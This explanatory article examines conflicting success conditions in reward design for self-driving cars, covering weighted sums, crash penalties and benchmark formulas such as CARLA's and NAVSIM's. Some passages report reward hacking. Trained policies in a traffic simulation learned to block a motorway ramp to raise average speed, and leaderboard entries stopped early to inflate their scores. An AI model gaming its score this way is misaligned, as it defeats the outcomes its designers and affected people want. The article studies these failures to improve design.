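# Conflicting success conditions in training AI to make decisions, with self-driving cars as the example

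## What are success conditions, and when do they conflict?

A success condition is one of the standards people use to judge a system that makes decisions. A self-driving car has several, such as reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, obeying the law and riding smoothly. Research papers mostly call these "objectives". *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reviews the scores that researchers use to train driving software and sorts the objectives into safety, progress, comfort and conformance with traffic rules. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer list, which includes fuel use, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it, including pollution and effects on the climate.

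Success conditions conflict in other fields too. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose operators store water through winter and spring for the irrigation season, which raises the risk of a flood.

The conditions are usually compatible. A car that keeps its distance, for example, can usually also brake gently. They conflict in particular situations, and one example is enough to introduce most of the ideas.

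### A van on a two-lane road

A self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane, on a road with one lane each way and a solid line between them. Passing the van would let the car make progress, but it would have to cross the line, which is illegal. To pass safely, the car needs a gap in the oncoming traffic long enough to pull out and get back in, and the van hides part of the road where that traffic would appear. If the car pulls out and the gap is shorter than it looked, it will have to brake hard, which is uncomfortable. Waiting is legal, safe and comfortable, but the car makes no progress until the van moves.

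The scene assumes that crossing the line is banned, but the rule differs between countries. The British Highway Code allows a driver to cross even double white centre lines to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe, as *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) sets out. French rules are stricter. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes nearly the same scene in France, with a broken-down car, a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. A car that strictly obeys the rules there has to wait until the broken-down car moves, perhaps for hours. A human driver waits a while, checks the opposite lane and crosses, and a police officer on the spot might even order it.

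The conflict also exists only if the car's makers have given it both conditions. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* reports a test of a BMW lane-change assistant that did not distinguish double centre lines from other markings and would have steered across a double solid line on a country road. The assistant had no conflict between making progress and obeying the law on centre lines, because obeying that law was not one of its conditions.

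### From a trip to a number

The driving software discussed here follows a policy, which is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does. Many times a second, the policy takes in data such as camera images and the car's speed, and outputs steering and acceleration. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, without instructions for maneuvers such as passing a van. A formula produces a number at each step, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the network to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip. Because traffic is partly random, the algorithm uses the expected return, which is the average over the trips a policy would produce. Many set-ups also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues,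 2020) explains that a low factor makes a policy short-sighted.

Four success conditions yield four numbers at each step, and the standard algorithms take one. The usual way to get from four to one is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

Here r1 to rn are the scores on the n conditions at one step, w1 to wn are fixed weights that the designer picks, and R is the reward.

Suppose the car in the van scene is scored only on progress and law, with invented numbers. It gains one point of progress for every second it moves at normal speed, and loses one point on the law for every second it spends across the line. Passing the van takes six seconds. If progress has a weight of 1 and the law a weight of 5, crossing loses 6 × 5 = 30 points, while waiting forgoes one point for each second the van stays. Waiting has the higher return if the van leaves within 30 seconds, and crossing does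 if it stays longer. With a weight of 100 on the law, the switch comes at ten minutes. In general, it comes after 6 × (law weight ÷ progress weight) seconds. The weights therefore determine how long the car should wait before it breaks the law, even if the designer never thought about that question.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) discusses a car blocked by a single static obstacle. If the reward penalizes lack of progress, the penalties add up while the car waits, and their sum can exceed the one-off penalty for a collision. Driving into the obstacle then has a higher return than waiting.

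Weights are also hard to interpret unless the scores share a scale. Progress is measured in metres, comfort in metres per second squared, and legal consequences, as Knox and colleagues point out, in fines, hours lost to courts and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. *Balancing Progress and Safety* therefore scores each objective from zero to one, so that a weight shows roughly how much its condition contributes, although this does not help in choosing the weights.

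Single scores are still in everyday use. Many recent driving models first imitate recorded human driving and then go through a second stage of training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one common reward for that stage, a benchmark's own score, which combines collision avoidance, staying on drivable road, time to collision, comfort and progress into one number.

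### Contra-indicative impulses and the Pareto front

Contra-indicative impulses are two success conditions that favour opposite actions in the same situation. The term is not established. The usual term in the literature is "conflicting objectives", and Hayes and colleagues call the objectives of real problems "multiple, often conflicting". The separate term is useful because it refers to a particular moment on the road, such as when the car is behind the van and progress favours pulling out but the law favours staying put. "Conflicting objectives" often means that no available policy does best on every condition over whole trips. One kind of conflict can occur without the other, since a policy may avoid the moments in which the conditions clash.

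Hayes and colleagues compare policies by keeping the scores separate, so each policy has one expected return per condition. Policy A Pareto-dominates policy B if A does at least as well as B on every condition and better on at least one. If Vi is the expected return on condition i, this means Vi(A) ≥ Vi(B) for every i and Vi(A) > Vi(B) for some i. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates (*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, 2014). On the front, the return on one condition can improve only if the return on at least one other falls (*Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). When neither of two policies dominates the other, the scores alone do not rank them, and someone has to decide how large a gain on one condition makes up for a given loss on another.

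In *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several driving policies on a simulated three-lane highway and measured, among other things, their mean speed and collision rate. The table shows four of these policies. DQN chooses among a few fixed manoeuvres, such as a lane change to the left. SAC-C outputs steering and acceleration directly. SAC-H and HPA-MoEC (their proposed method) combine the two approaches.

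| Policy | Mean speed (m/s) | Collision rate | Policies that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-C | 6.95 | 0.01% | none |
| DQN | 8.18 | 0.38% | SAC-H, HPA-MoEC |
| SAC-H | 9.62 | 0.12% | HPA-MoEC |
| HPA-MoEC | 10.87 | 0.04% | none |

HPA-MoEC is a third faster than DQN and has about a tenth of its collision rate, so DQN's speed did not require that many crashes. DQN drove badly, and a policy that far below the Pareto front can still improve on both speed and safety. Comparing DQN with SAC-C alone would suggest that the two conditions conflict, because DQN is 1.2 metres per second faster and has 38 times the collision rate. Among these four policies, a real trade-off remains only between SAC-C and HPA-MoEC, and a fifth policy might dominate both.

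Jin and colleagues gave safety a weight of 0.4 and everything else 0.6 for all these policies, so the differences between them come from how each method learnt and which actions it could take, not from different weights. The results are good evidence for the general point but weaker evidence for the exact figures, because the winner is the researchers' own method and they tuned the baselines themselves. The collision rates are also tiny. Each policy drove 200 test episodes, so a single crash would be 0.5% of episodes. The reported rates are lower than that, so they presumably count something finer than episodes, and the gap between 0.01% and 0.04% may rest on few crashes. The pattern repeated against recorded traffic from a real highway, where SAC-C drove at 10.12 metres per second with a collision rate of 0.00%, and HPA-MoEC at 15.27 with a rate of 0.01%.

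On the two-lane road, a car that always pulls up close behind the van sees almost nothing of the opposite lane. It misses usable gaps, and when it does go, it has to pull out without seeing what's coming, so it is both slow and dangerous. A car that stops ten metres further back can see past the van, so it can be both faster and safer. When the car is right behind the van, progress and safety do favour opposite actions, but it is in that position only because of how it drove earlier.

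### Where conflicts come from

Some conflicts between success conditions remain even when the car drives well, and they do not all have the same cause. A designer needs to know the cause to tell what would help: a change of speed, a better sensor, a decision by someone with the authority to make it, or a better way of scoring the car's driving.

The hardest conflicts to remove come from physics. A car that travels at speed v and stops within distance d must brake at an average of v²/(2d). At 50 kilometres per hour, stopping within 40 metres takes about 2.4 metres per second squared, and stopping within 20 metres takes about 4.8. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the safety condition therefore favours harder braking than the comfort condition does. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found two published rewards that penalise hard braking and noted that such a penalty could work against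 safety. Progress and safety also conflict, because a car must move to arrive and its risk rises as soon as it moves. Training cannot change the braking formula, but a policy can change the values that go into it, for instance by passing parked vans at 25 kilometres per hour, where the same 20-metre stop needs a quarter of the deceleration. Driving more slowly eases the conflict between safety and comfort, but some of it becomes a conflict between safety and progress.

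Uncertainty creates conflicts that would disappear if the car had more information. Suppose the camera picks up a dark shape at the corner of the van, which may be a pedestrian's leg or a shadow. The car should stop for a leg and carry on for a shadow, so safety and progress conflict only because the policy must act before it can tell which it is. The perception software estimates the probability p that the shape is a pedestrian, and the designer has to choose the value of p above which the car brakes. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer pedestrians but stops for more shadows. If the harm of missing a pedestrian is M and the harm of a needless stop is F, braking has the lower expected harm whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If M is 999 times F, the car should brake when p is above one in a thousand. For shapes right at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 stops are needless, and each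 may surprise the driver behind. Better sensors reduce this trade-off, but even a perfect planner would still face it because, as Kiran and colleagues note, uncertainty in perception carries over into every later stage of the driving system.

Sometimes the car has all the information it needs, but people want different things from it. At the van, the passenger wants to keep going. A pedestrian about to step out from behind the van is better off if the car creeps past or stays where it is. The city wants drivers to respect road markings, but it also wants traffic to keep moving. Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in how a car drives, including manufacturers, taxi firms, regulators, cyclists and residents. They observe that the weight each deserves may differ between regions, and even between contexts for the same car.

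Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented 18 experts on automated vehicles with a scenario much like the van scene. A passenger will reach an important meeting on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed, but a cyclist ahead is travelling at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, and no safe passing zone is visible from the car, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment. In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the traffic rule, and saw trade-offs among efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Across all the interviews, the study identified thirteen categories of reasons that a car's planning should consider. Twelve of the experts worked in universities and six in industry, so the study is better evidence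 of which considerations matter than of how passengers or cyclists would rank them. Suryana and colleagues also explain that official benchmarks for automated driving seldom cover such cases because the benchmarks concern emergencies, such as another car cutting in, where avoiding the crash is good for everybody.

Someone has to decide whose interest gives way in the cyclist case, because better brakes or cameras would not settle it. With a weighted sum, the engineer who sets the weights makes that decision in practice. Hayes and colleagues object to this. In their reservoir example, the choice between irrigation and flood risk belongs to a government, and an engineer who writes a single reward is guessing at the government's preferences.

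The remaining source of conflict is the scoring itself. Knox and colleagues distinguish attributes of true utility, which are outcomes somebody wants from a drive, from shaping rewards, which are points for behaviour that tends to bring about those outcomes. Arriving and avoiding collisions are attributes of true utility. Points for staying in the middle of the lane are a shaping reward, because hardly anyone would care about lane position if it made no difference to anything else. Designers add shaping rewards because much of a trip's value becomes clear only at its end, and an algorithm with no earlier signal has trouble working out which of many thousands of small steering movements mattered. Knox and colleagues found shaping in most of the published driving rewards they examined.

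If the road is slightly wider, the car can pass the van without touching the solid line and only has to leave the middle of its lane. Passing is now lawful, safe, smooth and good for progress, so none of the outcomes that people care about conflict. But a car rewarded for staying in mid-lane still loses reward by passing. A designer who sees the progress score rise as the lane-keeping score falls may start to adjust their weights, when the fault is that the lane-keeping measure no longer tracks anything that anyone wants. Knox and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In another case, developers reported that their racing-game driver missed the best racing lines partly because its reward held it to the centre of the track. The more such terms a reward contains,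 the more ways they can conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to keep only the necessary terms, since a surplus can introduce conflicting learning signals and obscure the main task.

Rewarding a true attribute can also discourage a good action. Saving fuel is a real goal, but it discourages a car from accelerating out of the path of a lorry. Knox and colleagues discuss this example and argue that, with a correct weight on fuel, the benefit of avoiding the collision would far outweigh the fuel used. A trade between two true attributes can leave the drive better as a whole, whereas shaping points can go up while the drive as a whole gets worse. Their argument is sound if the weight is correct, but their own inquiries found that researchers usually choose weights by trial and error. With a bad weight on fuel, the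 car may well stay in the lorry's path.

Shaping is not always harmful. A small body of theory gives conditions under which added points leave the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers keep to these conditions and write down the true reward separately from the shaping. Without that separation, a designer may see faster learning and not notice that the best policy under the new score drives worse than the best one under the old score.

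Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two kinds of reward is not always clear, and the solid line in the van scene is an example. Road authorities paint such lines largely to prevent head-on crashes. If that were their whole purpose, "do not cross" would be a stand-in for safety, and on an empty road with a clear view, law and progress would conflict only as measures. But Knox and colleagues count obeying the law among the attributes of driving's true utility. A city can have reasons to want obedience even on an empty road, such as that other drivers plan around it, or that car makers should not be the ones to grant exceptions. In that case, the passenger's and the city's goals really do conflict. The framework that Suryana and colleagues built from interviews with 18 experts, none of them from a road authority, allows some pragmatic departures from the rules where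 strict obedience would undermine more important values.

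## What does a single score hide?

A weighted sum determines, for every pair of success conditions, how much gain on one offsets a loss on the other. In the van scene, the weights set how many seconds of delay counted the same as one second across the line. A designer can use the same arithmetic before training starts to work out how much gain on the other conditions would offset a crash.

### The price of a crash

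Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, and a crash subtracts C points and ends the trip. Staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5 − C. If C is 3, crashing halfway scores 2, which is higher than the score for staying parked.

Any C above 5 puts those two trips in the right order, but the car may still be far too dangerous. A policy that drives D kilometres in total and crashes n times scores D − C·n, which is above zero if the car averages more than C kilometres per crash. With C = 105, the indifference point (the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same) is one crash per 105 kilometres. A car that crashes once every 110 kilometres therefore outscores a parked one. Someone who drives 30 kilometres a day would crash about twice a week at that rate. A designer who would rather leave the car parked than accept more than one crash per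 100,000 kilometres has to set C at 100,000, ten thousand times the score of a perfect trip.

Penalties for waiting can add up to more than even a sensible penalty for a collision. Knox and colleagues describe a reward that Isele and colleagues used for crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Suppose something blocks the way for T seconds. Waiting and then crossing scores about 1 − 0.05T, while immediately driving into the obstacle scores −10. If the wait is longer than 220 seconds, the collision scores higher.

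Isele and colleagues' car would never have reached that point, for two reasons that do not appear in the list of rewards. Their test drives lasted at most 60 seconds, which limits the waiting penalty to 3 points. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which limits the penalty for even an endless wait to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point. Someone who copied the three numbers into a simulator with longer trips and no discount would lose both protections. Abouelazm and colleagues described the problem of accumulating penalties and think new weights may ease it without fully solving it. In their reward, a trip that runs out of time ends without a penalty, so the car has less reason to avoid a long wait.

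### Would the score rather crash or park?

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to published research in a survey that first appeared in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten of these closely and asked the researchers for details missing from the papers. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

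Their simplest test compares a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards were described in enough detail to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine scored the crashing drive higher. In one of the ten, by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 points for a collision. The penalty therefore cancels only the points earned in about a fifth of a second, or one metre of road.

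Knox and colleagues also calculated indifference points. Let p be the share of drives that succeed when the car sets off, and let G be the total score of a drive. The score is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(park) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p and multiplying (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) by the length of a successful trip gives kilometres per crash. The 0.5 accounts for the half of the route covered on each trip that ends in a crash. In the example with C = 105, the equation is 0 = 10p − 100(1 − p), so there are ten successful trips for every crash, and the result is again 105 kilometres per crash.

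"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" calculates, for nine rewards, the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. It compares these rates with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score higher than a parked car.

The human figures are rough. They count collisions reported to the police, while a simulator may count every bump, and the figure for the drunk teenager is the ordinary teenage rate multiplied by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards. They calculated all scores without a discount factor, although nearly all the papers used one in training. None of this comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000. But an indifference point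 describes only the score. The trained car may drive much more safely than that threshold, because a trip without a crash still scores higher than a trip with one.

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they chose such numbers. All eight had written down a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way suit the algorithm, simulator and length of training that the researchers happened to use. A small crash penalty may produce a decent driver in light simulated traffic, which leaves nobody with a reason to calculate what the penalty implies elsewhere. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of choosing weights by trial and error. They accept the method for choosing shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when watching the car changes the designer's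 mind about what good driving is.

The crash-or-park comparison and the indifference points belong to a set of eight checks, which Knox and colleagues offer for any reward:

| Check | What signals a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes points for behaviour thought to help, with no assurance that the best policies stay the same |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, and the score ranks them the other way round |
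| 3. Indifference points | Driving outscores parking at a crash risk that people would not accept |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained car shows a pattern of bad behaviour that raises its score |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term in the reward |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the trained car did well |
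| 8. Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a drive |

A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning. Knox and colleagues counted missing attributes as a warning in the preprint but later reclassified them as a fault.

The fourth check needs a trained car, because the designer has to see the bad behaviour first. The designer then writes a version of the same drive with only that behaviour removed and compares the two scores. If the drive with the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole, as with a car that learnt to wait at green lights. The sixth check catches less obvious conflicts. For example, a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalises a dented bumper twice, so the total penalty for a crash is higher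 than either weight alone would give.

### The car that never moves

A practical argument for a small crash penalty is that a large one can stop a car from learning to drive. A policy drives terribly at the start of training. If it crashes every kilometre and the crash penalty C is 100,000, driving loses about 100,000 points per kilometre. Staying parked scores higher, so the training algorithm correctly selects it. A parked car gathers no experience, so it never learns to drive well enough to score higher by driving. Abouelazm and colleagues cite the same danger as their reason for not giving progress the lowest weight.

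Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or could add shaping rewards under the conditions that leave the best policies unchanged. They add that no fixed lenient penalty works, because the penalty would have to grow with the car's skill. A C of 0.5 is low enough to get a car moving if it crashes every kilometre, but once the car manages 50 kilometres per crash, the same C hardly discourages crashing. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level people would accept on real roads, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

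The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it and list such a demonstration as future work. Designers have continued to use small crash penalties. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving policy with a reward that gives 100 points for completing a route. Lesser faults, such as speeding, reduce the points the car earns while committing them. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. The researchers kept this penalty small so that, early in training, the policy would not lose reward by starting to drive. A car that crashes halfway through the route scores about 49, compared with 0 for a car that stays parked.

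This reward fails the crash-or-park test, yet the policy trained on it drove better than its rivals trained by reinforcement learning. In simulated towns, its collision rate was 0.36 with other vehicles and 0.01 with pedestrians. The rates for Roach, an earlier policy trained on a reward with many terms, were 2.42 and 0.45. Jaeger and colleagues trained their policy on 300 million samples of driving, about thirty times as many as earlier work used, so the reward does not explain all of the improvement. The result still shows that a reward can fail the test and produce a comparatively careful driver.

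This is because a crash also forfeits the points for the rest of the route. A car that crashes halfway scores 51 points less than one that finishes cleanly, and that comparison matters most while the car is passing a van. The crash-or-park test matters more when the question is whether the car should set off at all, for instance in heavy snow. But after 95 per cent of the route, only 5 points remain to forfeit, so the same crash loses the car 6 points instead of 51. If nothing else in the training corrects for this, hitting a pedestrian near the destination is penalised much less than hitting one near the start.

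### When stopping early wins

Researchers often compare driving systems by a benchmark score, which also sets how much of one goal makes up for a shortfall in another. Even a score that measures only progress can mislead. Knox and colleagues imagine one car that always stops halfway and another that completes half of its trips and declines to start the others. Both average 50 per cent of the route, but the first strands every passenger, and Knox and colleagues would rather use the second for their own commutes.

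CARLA is an open driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a drive's score was the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1. Each pedestrian hit multiplied it by 0.50, each vehicle hit by 0.60, each red light run by 0.70 and each stop sign run by 0.80. A car that stopped after 70 per cent of the route without an infraction scored 70 × 1 = 70. A car that completed the route but hit one vehicle scored 100 × 0.60 = 60.

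Stopping became more attractive the worse a car drove, as Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out. Suppose infractions come at a steady rate and multiply the score by I for each kilometre driven. On a route of L kilometres, a car that covers a fraction x of the route can expect a score of about

100 · x · I^(xL)

The first factor grows in proportion to distance, but the second shrinks exponentially. The score peaks after 1/ln(1/I) kilometres, whatever the length of the route. They estimated I at 0.43 for their own car, so its score peaked at 1.18 kilometres on routes that averaged more than ten kilometres. On routes of that length, finishing gives the highest score only if I is above 0.907.

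They then tried it, making the car stop after 1.5 kilometres to allow for error in the estimates. Route completion fell from 68.5 to 11.5 per cent, but the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the car's ability had not changed. That was a large gain for the leaderboard, where the best score under version 2.0 was only 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

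Other teams did the same. *CarLLaVA* (2024) describes a car that stops after a set distance because this can maximise the score. Its developers made it wait until the steering was nearly straight, so that it would not stop in an intersection, where other vehicles might hit it. Zimmerlin and colleagues noted that no good entry on the leaderboard completed more than 18.1 per cent of its routes, and concluded that all of them stopped early in some form, deliberately or not. That inference is weaker evidence than the teams' own admissions, since a car that drives poorly may get stuck without being designed to stop. The CARLA team confirmed that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their cars.

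In the two cases with a published method, engineers found the trick and added it by hand; the driving networks had not learnt it. The trick is therefore evidence of what the score rewarded, and a training algorithm that used the same score as its return would have rewarded it too.

In March 2025 CARLA changed the formula. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

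P = 1 / (1 + sum of c × number of infractions)

where c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.40 for a red light. Take a car that hits five vehicles in each half of its route:

| | Stops halfway, 5 collisions | Finishes, 10 collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 50 × 0.6^5 = 3.9 | 100 × 0.6^10 = 0.6 |
| Version 2.1 | 50 / (1 + 3.5) = 11.1 | 100 / (1 + 7) = 12.5 |

With a steady rate of infractions, driving on now always raises the expected score. However, CARLA's new formula can still reward stopping early. One collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 1/1.7, or 0.59, so a car that stops at 70 per cent of the route with no infractions still outscores one that finishes after hitting a vehicle. The new formula also penalises later crashes less. The first collision with a vehicle removes 41 per cent of the score, while the eleventh removes 8 per cent of what is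 left. Under the old formula, each collision removed 40 per cent of the remaining score.

### Beating the human driver on NAVSIM

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recorded real-world drives. Its score has the same five components as the benchmark score that Yang and colleagues describe as a common training reward, so its exchange rates can shape how a car drives as well as its rank. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula for the first version:

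score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its own fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable road. A zero on either makes the score for that scene zero. EP measures progress, TTC (time to collision) penalises coming too close to a crash, and C measures comfort. Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the benchmark averages the scores over many short scenes.

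Within a scene, no amount of progress makes up for a zero on collisions. The terms in the bracket trade off against one another. Losing all comfort lowers the score by 2/12, as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. But averaging over scenes lets high scores in some scenes make up for crashes in others. In figures that *TerraTransfer++* (2026) compiles, human drivers in the recordings score 94.8 out of 100, with full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on drivable road and time to collision. Nearly all the points they lose are for progress, where they score 87.5. A planner that got full marks in 95 scenes out of 100 and caused a crash with a score of zero in each of the other five would average 95.0, which is above the human score.

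The scenes last four seconds, so this imaginary planner would cause one crash for every 80 seconds of driving. The problem also appears with real planners that behave less badly. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives exact information about the scene, scores 89.1 in total and 94.6 on collisions. Human drivers score 100 on collisions. The planner's total is within six points of the human total, and a reader can't tell from the totals that collisions are part of the difference.

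Four seconds is also too short to cover passing the van. If passing takes six seconds, a scene that starts as the car pulls out ends before it gets back into its lane, so an oncoming car that would have met it at the fifth second doesn't affect the score. *S2Planner* explains that the planner submits one plan at the start and can't revise it, and that the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the car pulls out in front of somebody, the score therefore doesn't account for how the other driver would brake.

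The second version of NAVSIM is meant to fix some of this. *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) describes how it scores the first four seconds and then a set of prepared follow-up scenes, giving more weight to those that start near where the car's plan ended. It also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording incurred the same one. For example, a planner should lose no points for crossing the line to get round a parked van if the human crossed it too. This resolves some conflicts between obeying the law and making progress by relying on ordinary human judgement, but it also excuses a planner for making the same mistakes as a human who drove badly.

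Developers can change how training trades one measure against another without changing the benchmark. One planner, Qwen-Drive, trains with weights of 6, 4 and 2 on progress, time to collision and comfort, according to *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026). With these weights, a gain of 20 points in progress offsets a loss of 30 points in time to collision, compared with a loss of 20 under the official weights. Qwen-Drive's reward also includes points for staying close to the path the human drove, which may discourage some of the riskier plans.

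*When the Score Becomes the Target* examines how far the score shapes behaviour by comparing versions of the same planner trained by imitation and by reinforcement, including versions of Qwen-Drive and ReCogDrive. The architecture must stay fixed, because otherwise a better network could explain any difference in driving. The planners also need to be tested on other scenes and measures, since a planner trained to raise a score will usually do well on that score, whether or not it drives better.

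### What the score leaves out

The trade-offs so far have been between conditions that the score includes, but a planner can also violate conditions outside the score without losing points. *When the Score Becomes the Target* points out that the first version of NAVSIM measures whether a car keeps to the proper direction of travel but gives the measurement no weight. That version also has no term for traffic lights, so a planner could run a red light at an empty crossing without penalty. The second version includes both conditions in the score.

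Such gaps are common. Knox and colleagues compared the ten rewards they examined with their own list of what matters in driving, and judged that every reward lacked at least one item. They admit that this judgement is subjective, since a penalty on acceleration might partly cover fuel use and passenger comfort. Official figures cover even less. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the average distance driven between times when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver lowers that figure but may also prevent crashes, so the same caution can make a car look worse on disengagements and better on collisions.

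In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove that under certain assumptions, leaving one condition out of a score matters a great deal, even if the score gets the rest right. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of and each of which has a lowest possible value. The score rises with some attributes and ignores the others. All the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another. If a system keeps raising the score and settles at some final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest value.

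If an ignored attribute is still above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly without reducing the score and use the resources this frees to improve an attribute that the score includes. That would raise the score, so the system has not yet reached its final state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which people's overall utility can end up arbitrarily low. These conditions depend on whether gains in the scored attributes can make up for losses in the ignored ones.

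Applied to driving, the theorem would imply that a car scored only on progress and collisions ends up as uncomfortable as its brakes and tyres allow, as long as more discomfort allows more progress. But the theorem describes the result of a perfect search, and real training stops well before that. Two of Jin and colleagues' four highway policies could still have become both faster and safer, and an ignored condition such as gentle braking often improves along with a scored one. The theorem gives no estimate of how much comfort a given amount of training would remove. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can get better results if they can update the score as the system runs, or if the score can refer to all the attributes.

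In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens before that limit. They built simulated tasks with a true reward and a flawed substitute, then trained policies of varying capability on the substitute. In one task, a policy controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The true reward favours short journeys for everyone, and the substitute favours a high average speed. Smaller networks learnt to help traffic merge, but larger ones learnt to block the ramp with a controlled car so that traffic already on the motorway moved fast. This raised the average speed, while the drivers stuck behind the blocking car hardly moved.

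In ordinary traffic, higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys, so rewarding speed instead of journey time looks harmless. The two measures diverged only once a network was capable enough to learn to block the ramp, and the true reward then dropped sharply rather than gradually. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. The researchers deliberately chose flawed rewards, and the effect did not appear with every one, so the experiments show that greater capability can expose a flaw in a score but not how often it will.

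*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same traffic task to test a way of keeping a flawed score usable. The method starts from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably and penalises the new policy for moving too far from it. The paper found that comparing the situations the two policies bring about works better than comparing their individual actions. A car that stops on the ramp differs from the reference in only a few actions, but the queue behind it is a situation that the reference policy almost never produces. The method requires an acceptable reference policy, and a strong penalty also discourages improvements that the reference policy lacks.

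## Could a better single score be enough?

Designers can repair many of the faults described so far one at a time, by raising a crash penalty, adding a missing term for traffic lights or changing a benchmark's formula. But a single score may not be able to express everything people want from a driving policy, however carefully designers write it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the claim that one score can do this to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that the system receives at each step.

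### One number or several

In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three other DeepMind researchers make the bolder suggestion that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. They assume that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk.

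The best evidence offered for a single score is AlphaZero, a program that learnt the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Good play has to balance attack against defence and influence against territory. Earlier researchers had built separate objectives for separate skills and found them very hard to combine. AlphaZero's designers didn't have to set weights for attack and defence, because each mattered only as far as it helped to win, and the program learnt in training how much of each a position needed.

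The argument works well for conflicts between means. If lane position matters only because it affects safety, a car trained on safety can learn when to leave the middle of the lane. But driving has no single goal equivalent to winning a game, because the passenger's arrival and the pedestrian's safety each matter for their own sake. Someone still has to decide how to weigh them against each other before training can begin.

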